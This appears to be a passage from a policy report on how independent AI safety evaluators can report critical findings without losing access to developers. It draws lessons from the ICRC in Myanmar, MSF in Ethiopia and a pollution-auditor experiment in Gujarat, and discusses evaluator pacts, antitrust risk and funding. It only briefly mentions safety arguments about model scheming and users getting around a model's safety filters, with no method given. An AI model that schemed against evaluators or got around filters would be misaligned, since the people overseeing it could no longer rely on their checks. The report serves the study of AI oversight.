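The ICRC reserves the right to speak out when these conditions hold, but doesn't promise to. The condition about people's interests also leaves the hardest part of the decision to the ICRC, which has to consider long-term interests as well as immediate ones and can decide that keeping its access matters more than speaking out.

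David Rieff writes in Prospect's *Dangerous pity* (2005) that during the Second World War the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) knew about the Nazi death camps but kept quiet to protect its work with prisoners of war in German hands. According to Rieff, the ICRC now calls its conduct a tragic mistake.

### Myanmar in 2007

ICRC staff visited prisoners in Myanmar from 1999 until December 2005. The visits stopped because the military government would no longer respect the ICRC's standard procedures, such as private interviews. In 2006 the ICRC gave the government two summary reports and got no response. In March 2007 it said publicly that it could not restore a meaningful dialogue.

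On 29 June 2007 the ICRC condemned Myanmar's government in a press release (*Myanmar*, 2007). It said the armed forces were forcing thousands of prisoners a year to work as porters, and that some had been murdered. Near the Thai border, it said, soldiers had destroyed food supplies, killed civilians and forced villagers from their homes. The ICRC rarely issues such public condemnations. Oneindia (2007) listed five earlier cases in which the ICRC had aired such concerns, from Rhodesia in 1979 to the route of Israel's West Bank barrier in 2004.

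According to the *Myanmar* chapter of its 2007 annual report, the ICRC closed three field offices that year, cut its staff and ended its support for six rehabilitation centres. But it could still help families visit 642 prisoners, and it continued to support another rehabilitation centre. In May 2008, ten months after the condemnation, the authorities asked it to help prisons that Cyclone Nargis had damaged, according to the ICRC's *Myanmar* (2008). Prison visits resumed only in 2013, two years after the junta gave up power, according to AP's *Red Cross to resume visits to Myanmar detainees* (2013).

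The ICRC's prison visits had stopped 18 months before the condemnation, so it had little access left to lose by speaking out. The condemnation may have delayed the return of the visits, but the government's refusal to talk could explain the delay equally well.

Waiting also meant that the public learned of some abuses years after the ICRC did, since most of the evidence came from interviews between 2000 and 2005. Prisoners were still being used as porters when the public found out. But access clearly helped prisoners a lot. The ICRC (2014) reported that its sanitation and health projects had improved living conditions for more than 30,000 of them since the visits resumed.

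### MSF in Ethiopia

According to Weissman's *Silence Heals…from the Cold War to the War on Terror*, MSF's 1971 charter bound members not to comment publicly on events or on leaders who accepted their help. An MSF representative first broke that promise in 1977, to condemn the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and MSF's national sections removed it from the charter only in 1992. MSF nevertheless said in its 1999 Nobel Peace Prize speech, quoted in MSF (2024), that its founders had rejected the idea that humanitarian work requires silence.

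MSF's French section began work in northern Ethiopia in April 1984, during a famine. *Famine and Forced Relocations in Ethiopia 1984-1986* (Binet, 2026) collects documents and interviews from the time. The military government was moving hundreds of thousands of people from rebel areas in the north to the south, many by force. Soldiers rounded people up at the centres where they came for food. At Kelala, where 8,300 children were seriously malnourished, the government refused to let MSF open a feeding centre to shelter and treat them. MSF estimated that at least 3,500 of these children died.

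In October 1985, MSF France began saying publicly that the Ethiopian government was using aid to trap people for forced resettlement, and that up to 100,000 had died because of the transfers. It called for a three-month halt to the transfers and an international inquiry. On 2 December, the government expelled MSF France in a letter that "accepted" its "repeated offer" to withdraw.

MSF had to abandon medical and feeding programmes in four places. The government froze MSF's bank account and grounded its aircraft. MSF's Ethiopian employees, between 250 and 400 people according to press reports, probably suffered most. They were no longer paid, and MSF's administrator said many had been beaten and some jailed.

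MSF France was one of 47 private relief organisations in Ethiopia, and the others mostly stayed quiet. According to the minutes of an MSF board meeting in November, Concern and Save the Children agreed with MSF on the substance but preferred to negotiate, and admitted they didn't want to risk expulsion. A few days after MSF was expelled, Oxfam expressed "extreme concern" about the resettlement but had no plans to leave. MSF's Belgian section, which worked elsewhere in Ethiopia and had not seen forced transfers, stayed and took no public position. Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights group, argued that Ethiopia expelled MSF because other agencies would not back up its testimony. If so, that is a reason for evaluators to act together.

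### Whether MSF was right

The government temporarily suspended the transfers in 1986. Le Monde thought MSF had contributed to this but called its death figures dubious. MSF's president, Rony Brauman, readily acknowledged that they were rough estimates. The government had already paused the transfers once, in July 1985, before MSF's campaign, so it may have had other reasons for the 1986 suspension.

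The campaign also hurt organisations that had not joined it. Brauman later recalled that fundraising collapsed at several other aid groups after he wrote about Ethiopia for Reader's Digest, but that MSF came out of the affair stronger in France. In 1987 Ethiopia offered to let MSF France return if it signed one letter saying its accusations were untrue and another promising silence. MSF refused and went back only in 1991, after the regime had fallen.

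Brian Barder, the British ambassador to Ethiopia at the time, remained a fierce critic. In *Live Aid, the NGOs, and the Ethiopian famine* (2005) he argued that the death figures were seriously exaggerated, that Western donors had objected forcefully in private, and that resettlement would have gone ahead whatever aid groups did. He accused MSF of putting political principles above feeding the starving. At a conference in 1986, activists from other aid groups shouted to ask how many children MSF's departure had killed. Brauman replied that staying and keeping quiet would have meant "accepting the unacceptable".

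Opinion has since moved towards MSF's view that relief work can become part of the problem, which The New Republic's *Bob Geldof and the Dangers of Foreign Aid* describes as commonplace among aid organisations today. Even if MSF was right about how the government used aid, getting expelled could have done its patients more harm than good. None of these accounts compares the lives lost in the camps MSF left with the lives saved by the pause in transfers.

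MSF's other campaigns show that speaking out can be mistaken, and that it can provoke less retaliation than expected. In 1980 its leaders marched to the Cambodian border to demand food deliveries for a famine that they learned years later had not existed. In 1992 Brauman called for war against Serb nationalists in Bosnia, and according to Weissman the Serb militias don't seem to have retaliated directly.

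### A confidential organisation alongside an outspoken one

The two approaches can complement each other. Shortly before the expulsion, MSF staff in the town of Sekota found about 200 people locked in a derelict church, awaiting transfer to the south. They protested and demanded to check whether any patients were among the captives. The authorities refused, but an ICRC delegate examined people in the church and got 30 of the ICRC's own patients out. After the expulsion, MSF France campaigned in Europe and the United States while the Belgian section kept treating Ethiopians.

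But a government can claim the support of organisations that stay. Five days before it expelled MSF, Ethiopia publicly listed Concern and the Lutheran World Federation among the backers of its resettlement programme. A developer could likewise cite a confidential evaluator's continued work as a sign that critics were exaggerating.

This division of labour would also be harder to arrange in AI. Many aid workers in Ethiopia saw the round-ups, and researchers could interview refugees who had fled to Sudan. But if all the evaluators with pre-release access to a model keep their findings confidential, an outspoken organisation has little to report until the model is public.

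### What a rule published in advance changes

MSF had no guidelines on speaking out in 1985, so the Ethiopian government could only guess what would make it go to the press. Bernard Lapeyre, a logistician at one of MSF's camps, recalled that the coordinator in Addis Ababa would phone Brauman in Paris, who would happen to be with a BBC reporter. Lapeyre said nobody thought about the risk of expulsion.

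If an organisation publishes its conditions for speaking out before it starts work, its host knows what will trigger publicity and can avoid it by fixing the problem. The host also has less reason to treat a public statement as a betrayal. Outsiders can interpret silence more easily, because they know the organisation had committed to speak out if it found a serious problem and failed to get it fixed. Staff under pressure can point to an earlier commitment, and an evaluator that backed down a week before a launch would be breaking its own rule, not just being cautious.

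These benefits depend on a clear threshold, and the ICRC doesn't define "major". In the earlier example, silence from an evaluator that dissented from 80% of inadequate releases cut readers' estimate of the risk from 20% to just under 5%. If a vague threshold let the evaluator justify dissenting from only 40% of them, its silence would lower the estimate only to 13%.

The problem with a clear threshold is that hosts can stay just below it. Myanmar's government made the ICRC's decision easier by refusing to talk. A more tactful government might have avoided condemnation for years by holding regular meetings and making small concessions. A developer could do the same by promising to fix a fault soon after launch.

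Hosts can also forbid publicity from the start. Weissman writes that a growing number of countries, including Ethiopia and Russia, require MSF to keep strict confidentiality. The publication terms in AI contracts can have the same effect, so an evaluator would need a contract that lets it follow its rule on speaking out.

### A possible rule for AI evaluators

The following draft adapts the ICRC's conditions to AI. It is an illustration, not any organisation's policy. The evaluator would publish it before accepting access, and would commit to dissenting publicly if all of these conditions held:

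1. The developer claims that its model is below a danger threshold in its own safety framework, and the evaluator concludes that the evidence doesn't support this. The version of the framework in force when access began would apply, so the developer couldn't escape by changing it.
2. The evaluator's conclusion rests on its own tests or on records it has checked, and a colleague outside the project has reviewed it.
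3. The evaluator has sent the developer its objection in writing, and the developer has not resolved it within five working days or by the day before release, whichever comes first.
4. The evaluator can state its conclusion without revealing details that would help someone cause harm.

The evaluator would also promise not to stay silent to protect its future access. If it had too little time or information to reach a conclusion, it would say so on the day of release, much as the ICRC can announce that its talks are failing. Once a year it would publish how many written objections it had made and how many the developers had resolved, which would make it harder for a developer to stay just below the threshold unnoticed.

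The rule could force an evaluator to damage a useful relationship over a borderline case, and developers might choose evaluators that had made no such promise. It would work better if several evaluators adopted it.

### Where the comparison fails

The ICRC has a much stronger position than any AI evaluator. It explains that states gave it a mandate to help victims of armed conflict, and it judges governments by treaties they have signed. An AI evaluator usually has only a contract, and no treaty defines an adequate safety argument. A developer that dislikes an evaluator can hire another, but no other organisation has the ICRC's mandate.

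The ICRC can also spend longer on private persuasion than an AI evaluator can. It tried for 18 months to restore its prison visits in Myanmar before it condemned the government publicly, whereas an evaluator may have a week between receiving a model and the model's release. If the evaluator raised its concerns privately for even a month, the model would often be released before the month was over.

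In one respect, dissent is easier for an AI evaluator than it was for MSF. MSF left sick and starving people behind in Ethiopia, and its local employees faced violence. An evaluator that loses access leaves a later model untested, which could be dangerous, but it doesn't abandon patients in the middle of treatment. But an evaluator may have to wait longer to return. MSF France got back into Ethiopia, and the ICRC into Myanmar's prisons, only after the governments that had shut them out lost power. A developer's management may stay in place for as long as the company lasts.

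## Evaluators acting together: the AI Evaluator Forum

Cultural Survival thought that Ethiopia could expel MSF because other aid agencies would not back its testimony. AI evaluators could try to avoid such isolation by acting together, and many already belong to the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum has published a disclosure standard and a list of demands to developers. But its members have not publicly promised to support one another if a developer drops one of them. In November 2026, the organisation that chairs the forum accepted terms from OpenAI that fell short of the forum's demands.

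### The forum and its standard

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve member organisations. They include METR, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which the former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage founded.

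In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its first-named author is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist about the terms of an evaluation. The checklist covers whether the developer had organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, and the forum also counts Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard as a sign of emerging consensus about the conditions independent evaluators need.

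AEF-1 helps readers compare evaluations, but it does little about evaluators' fear of losing access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he wants the developer to invite him back. AEF-1's disclosure checklist can't reveal that motive, but it could include a question about whether the evaluator is negotiating with the developer about future access.

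Bak-Coleman also found gaps that would be easier to close. The question about employment covers only current jobs, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still answer "No", though it disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report.

### The letter of September 2026

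On 18 September, days after Amodei and Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, the forum published a letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, had backed it. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter, and Transluce later reported more than 200 signatures. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the letter did not commit any organisation.

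The AI Evaluator Forum set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the developer and keep full editorial control.
- Each developer should admit several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, with narrow and time-limited redactions, and speak directly to the developer's board.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they can rely on even then.
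- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

These conditions describe how developers should behave and what an evaluation needs in order to be credible, but they do not commit evaluators to rejecting worse terms or to refusing work that another evaluator lost by dissenting.

No developer appears to have accepted all five conditions. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that, four days after the letter, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, in which it asked for time to fix findings before publication. In November, OpenAI told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The forum's conditions were two months old by then, so OpenAI presumably meant that the industry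 had not agreed on any. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's own protocols for employee discussions, disputes and publication. If other developers copy them, a company under assessment will have written the standard terms.

Transluce is one of OpenAI's four assessors. The table compares the forum's conditions with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

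| Subject | What the forum asked for | What Transluce accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees doing similar work | A handful of models and selected records, which Transluce says is not "employee-like" |
| Editorial control | Full | Transluce has it, subject to the limits on publication below |
| Limits on publication | Redactions only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
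| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can take concerns to a board committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and secure funding | Transluce mentions no protection |

Transluce had reasons to accept. It calls the six-week pilot a first step, takes no payment beyond computing and equipment, and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next.

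### Three levels of coordination

The easiest way for evaluators to coordinate is to use common contract terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates to save drafting time. A template would also make it easier to see when a developer insists on worse terms. Evaluators have partly adopted a common form of disclosure in AEF-1, but they have not adopted a common contract. Even Apollo's and Transluce's agreements with OpenAI differ in length and in their limits on publication.

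Both agreements let the evaluators explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the pilot.

Evaluators could go further by jointly publishing their disagreements with a developer. If METR, Apollo and Transluce all objected to a safety argument on the same day, the developer would find it harder to single one out. The letter asks developers to let evaluators discuss their differences publicly, but no group appears to have a procedure for joint objections. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident together, but as a single team with shared access. Evaluators with separate contracts may not be allowed to tell each other what they found.

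The most ambitious step would be a pact among evaluators not to replace any evaluator that a developer had dropped for dissent. No group has announced such a pact. Evaluators would be seeking, by private agreement, the access that Brundage and colleagues want from a mature auditing system, which is secure whatever the evaluator finds.

### How likely a pact is to hold

Suppose six evaluators join a pact not to replace any member dropped for dissenting, and a developer drops one of them. Even if each of the other five has an 80% chance of keeping the pact, independently of the rest, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The developer therefore has about a 67% chance of finding a replacement.

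The table shows how this probability changes with the members' loyalty and the size of the pact. The last column is for a pact of twelve, the number of organisations in the forum, though many of them could not do the same work.

| Chance that each member breaks the pact | 2 other members | 5 other members | 11 other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 43% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 69% |
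| 20% | 36% | 67% | 91% |

A larger pact seems weaker in this table because the table also assumes a larger field, which gives the developer more evaluators to ask for a replacement. Persuading an existing evaluator to join the pact still helps, since evaluators outside it would presumably be more willing than members to step in.

A single new firm outside the pact can undo it. If that firm would accept the work with probability 0.5, the developer's chance of finding a replacement rises from 67% to 84%. If the firm would certainly accept, the chance is 100%, even if all five members keep to the pact.

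New evaluators are already entering the field. Accenture has begun evaluating Anthropic's models, and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, the firm's chief executive, Desai (2026), criticised what she saw as a loophole in the White House accord with AI companies. There is no evidence that either firm would agree to replace a critic. But neither is obliged to refuse, and a commercial firm would need a good reason to turn down a large client.

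A pact that holds could make dissent much less risky. In the earlier example, a 30-point rise in the risk of losing access put the threshold for dissent at 12. Suppose the developer wants some outside testing, so it drops a critic only if it can find a replacement. If each of five other members would break the pact 20% of the time, the added risk falls to about 20 points and the threshold to 8. If each would break it only 2% of the time, the threshold falls to just over 1. If a newcomer is certain to take the critic's place, the threshold returns to 12.

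These figures depend on the developer preferring a critic to no evaluator. If it prefers no outside testing, the pact does not protect the dissenter, and no outsider tests the next model. Even when the pact works as planned, it can keep out a successor who would be just as frank as the evaluator the developer dropped.

The assumption that members decide independently also matters, because a pact would hold better among organisations that think alike. If all five nearly always reached the same judgement, and in 20% of cases thought the dissenter was wrong and felt free to replace it, each member would still break the pact 20% of the time. But they would break it on the same occasions, so the developer's chance of finding a replacement would be only about 20%.

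### Free riding and unequal skills

Every evaluator benefits if the others refuse to replace a critic, but each can gain by taking the work itself. In the running example, a pact to refuse such work can save an evaluator at most 12 each time it dissents, while breaking the pact might bring in access worth 40. An evaluator that expects to dissent only rarely has little selfish reason to keep the pact.

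A public promise would reduce the temptation, because other evaluators, funders and journalists would notice a breach. The access may also be worth less than 40 to an evaluator that intends to be frank, since the developer has just dropped a frank one. Neither would do much to sway a firm that mainly wants developers' business.

A developer might not need to recruit anyone to replace an evaluator it drops. OpenAI had four assessors in November, so it could drop one and give the other three more time. The forum demands that every developer admit several evaluators, which would bring in more viewpoints but also make each evaluator easier to drop. A pact would have to specify whether members may expand work they are already doing.

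Differences in skill can make a dissenting evaluator harder to replace. Apollo and SecureBio, for example, could not easily do each other's jobs. If only two of the five remaining members could replace the dissenter, the developer's chance of finding a replacement would fall from 67% to 36%. But this protection is weaker if the developer mainly wants to say that outsiders tested its model, since a less suitable evaluator would be enough for that.

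Specialisation also makes it harder to know when the pact should apply. SecureBio might have to give up work because Apollo objected to a safety argument about scheming, and SecureBio's staff may not be equipped to judge that objection. The members could ask a qualified outsider to confirm that the objection was reasonable before the pact took effect. But the outsider would need to see the evidence, and the developer could refuse access.

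### Groupthink and the look of a political bloc

Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members belong to one network of donors, former AI company employees and effective altruist charities. (Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, and some of its donors have long funded work on AI risk.) One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding advisor at Transluce. These ties make it more likely that several evaluators will make the same mistake, though they don't prove that anyone's findings are biased.

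Suppose three evaluators each wrongly object to 10% of sound releases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will object to one sound release in 1,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will object to one in ten, and their joint objection will be no stronger evidence than a single evaluator's. A shared outlook makes a pact easier to keep, but it would also make the members' agreement weaker evidence of a problem with the release.

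Evaluators can reduce this problem by writing down their conclusions before they see each other's, then publishing the differences with the joint statement. A pact could also protect a dissenter without requiring the other evaluators to agree with the dissent. For example, METR could decline to replace Apollo while saying publicly that it found Apollo's objection unconvincing.

Outsiders may distrust evaluators who act together, even if each reasons independently. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if evaluators of oil companies were funded by donors who had invested in those companies. A developer could also claim that evaluators who jointly refused to work with it were campaigning to slow AI development. Either suspicion could make evaluators less credible and their dissent less useful.

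The forum has some defence against this, because its letter drew support from well beyond the organisations that study catastrophic risks. The signatories included Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. A pact would need similarly broad membership and a narrow purpose. It would be hard to describe as a campaign against AI if it covered only retaliation for a documented objection, but that description would be fair if members also used it to demand a pause in development.

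### Antitrust law

American competition law may be the most serious obstacle to a pact. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended poor people for fees set by law, jointly refused new cases until the city raised those fees, which it did within weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The Federal Trade Commission did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power, and it did not matter that higher fees might have improved the defence of the poor. The Court also held that the right to free speech did not protect the boycott, because the lawyers were seeking an economic advantage for themselves.

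A pact among evaluators would also be an agreement among competitors to refuse work. Evaluators could argue that they made it to protect honest reporting, not to raise their fees, and that METR takes no payment for its assessments. A court might then weigh the pact's benefits against its harm to competition instead of automatically ruling it illegal. But nonprofits are not exempt from the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Any free computing an evaluator receives is worth money, and members that charge for evaluations would have a commercial interest in keeping rivals from replacing them.

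An appeal to public safety might not save the pact either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. No court appears to have ruled on a pact like this one, so its legality is uncertain. That uncertainty alone could deter a small nonprofit, because a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times its losses.

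Weaker forms of coordination are legally safer. Evaluators can generally share a disclosure standard such as AEF-1 if each decides for itself which contracts to accept, but an agreement to reject every contract below a common minimum would look more like the lawyers' boycott. A joint publication is mostly speech, though evaluators should not use it to discuss prices or divide up clients. They can also lobby together for a law against retaliation. In the lawyers' case, the Supreme Court said the lawyers' lobbying and publicity were protected even though their boycott was not. Evaluators that still wanted a pact could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge one.

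An evaluator could also adopt a policy by itself, since American law generally lets an organisation choose whom to work with. Before replacing another evaluator, it could insist on reading its predecessor's written objection and publishing whether the developer had resolved it. The next model would still get tested, and the developer would gain less from dropping a critic because the objection would pass to the successor. But evaluators would have to write their policies separately, because a court could treat coordinated policies as an agreement. Each would also need a contract that let it share its objection with a successor.

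## Who pays evaluators, and an experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A pact among evaluators would be meant to stop developers from replacing their critics. Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. Researchers tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the auditors reported much more honestly. But AI evaluators depend on developers mainly for access to unreleased models, which no funder can supply.

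### The experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. The state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could still look for a lenient auditor. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

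Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed a new system and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
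- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, at roughly 5% of readings.

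Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the new system did more than attract honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28%. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the 0.21 difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

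The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which also had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

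### Which parts of the package mattered

Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the repeat measurements. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker because the bonus began only in the second year. Reported pollution at treated plants then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group. The bonus probably caused this, but something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that repeat measurements helped on their own. At control plants, auditors reported more accurately if they had recently had a surprise check.

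The researchers expected the changes to work best together. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. A central fund for AI evaluators that copied only the method of payment might therefore achieve much less.

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditors, neither auditors nor officials have a say, and plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people checking the auditors might eventually collude with them.

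### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat system because it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. A developer has no fee to withhold from METR, but it can withhold the model or the free tokens. Gujarat's plants had no such option, since the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit.

Under the European code of practice, developers of the riskiest models need to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An evaluator would have less reason to feel grateful for credits that the developer had to provide.

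Grants make an evaluator less dependent on developers but more dependent on donors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the field's needs. Donors may also value an evaluator partly for its access to models, so an evaluator that quarrels with a developer could lose a grant as well as its access.

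Commercial evaluators have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors when the developer both chooses and pays them, as Anthropic does with Accenture. The conflict is more serious when the public relies on the result as an independent check, but a developer can reasonably choose and pay a chemist to help with its own assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes independent evaluations from reviews of the company's methods and from sessions in which specialists try a model on tasks in their own field.

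Publicly funded evaluators don't need a developer's fee, but they aren't guaranteed access either, as the British institute found with Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the US government agency NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing. People who had written to the agency worried that companies could capture the auditors they hired, and that there were too few qualified evaluators.

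### The charge that evaluators and donors belong to one movement

METR refuses developers' money, but some people still doubt that it is independent. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR.

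A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

The point about skill is a good explanation of why these ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. The direction in which they would bias an evaluator is also hard to predict. Donors who fear a catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, while friends at a developer might make the evaluator gentler, and the two pressures may not cancel out.

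Funders with different outlooks would help, and so would having a second organisation repeat some of the tests. Gujarat's audit firms became more accurate without cutting their ties to the industry. But their bias came largely from money, and a bonus for accuracy may do less to correct a mistaken belief shared by the evaluator, its donors and the people checking its work.

### What a funder can replace

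A donor can promise in advance to keep funding an evaluator that loses access. For an evaluator with 30 staff, each costing $300,000 a year, two years of support would cost $18 million. If the donor thinks there is a 30% chance of having to pay, the promise has an expected cost of $5.4 million. The promise should be in writing and should not depend on whether the donor agrees with the dissent. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to please the donor instead of the AI developer.

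Such a promise can stop an evaluator from keeping quiet to protect its income. In the report's running example, each future round of access was worth 10 and the threshold for dissent was 12. If a commercial evaluator also earns fees that it values at 5 per round, its threshold rises to 18. A donor who replaces the fees brings the threshold back to 12 but can't lower it further this way, because the rest of what the evaluator would lose is the good it could have done with access.

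Donors can also pay for lawyers to negotiate an evaluator's contract and to defend the evaluator if a developer sues. A small nonprofit might otherwise withdraw a justified criticism because it couldn't afford a lawsuit. But a lawyer can't do much for an evaluator that has clearly broken a valid confidentiality agreement.

Finally, donors can pay for tests of the model once it is on sale. If this testing does 4 units of good where earlier access would have done 10, the evaluator loses only 6 units per round and its threshold falls to about 7. The actual drop depends on how much an outsider can learn without the developer's help.

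### Testing after release

METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks three of them "No company involvement". The three reports covered DeepSeek-V3 in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in March, and other DeepSeek and Qwen models in June. All were Chinese models whose weights anyone could download.

An evaluator that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, fine-tune it and inspect its internal states, and the developer can't revoke that access after a critical report. But METR published its report on R1 about six weeks after the model's release, when the developer could no longer recall the copies people had downloaded. A serious finding could still have warned users or influenced the next model.

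An evaluator has much less freedom with a model it can reach only through the developer's service. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the evaluator may not know whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. Unlike the British institute, an ordinary customer can't have the filter switched off, and may break the developer's terms by trying to get around it.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven major AI companies' policies. None of the companies offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Leading companies' terms prohibited some safety research, so researchers who did it risked bans or lawsuits. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws. Some of these policies may have changed since February 2025.

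The researchers who conducted the review proposed a safe harbour, a promise that developers will not punish people who test their models in good faith. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for AI. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which had 34 authors, proposed combining protections for researchers with shared systems for reporting flaws. The Knight Institute, which had long sought a safe harbour for people who study social media platforms, supported the effort in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, also recommended safe harbours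 for outside evaluators.

A developer might reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. It could require testers to register, report dangerous findings privately first and stay away from other people's data. But if the developer alone decides who acted in good faith, it could use these rules to exclude critics, so somebody else should hear appeals.

Even a generous safe harbour would protect only testing of models that outsiders can already use. It wouldn't give them a model's raw chain of thought, a version of the model without safeguards, or models that a developer uses only internally. An evaluator that Anthropic had shut out also couldn't have bought access to a restricted model such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

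Repeating tests after a model's release could still encourage evaluators to report honestly, much as the repeat measurements did with auditors in Gujarat. A donor could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the published tests on each released model. If the first evaluator had distorted ten results, the second would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. An evaluator that replaced a critic would then have more reason to be careful. The second evaluator would have to allow for changes to the model between the two tests, because a late fix or a new filter might explain a different result.

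### Proposals for a central fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Leading developers would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate those that worked with only one company. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

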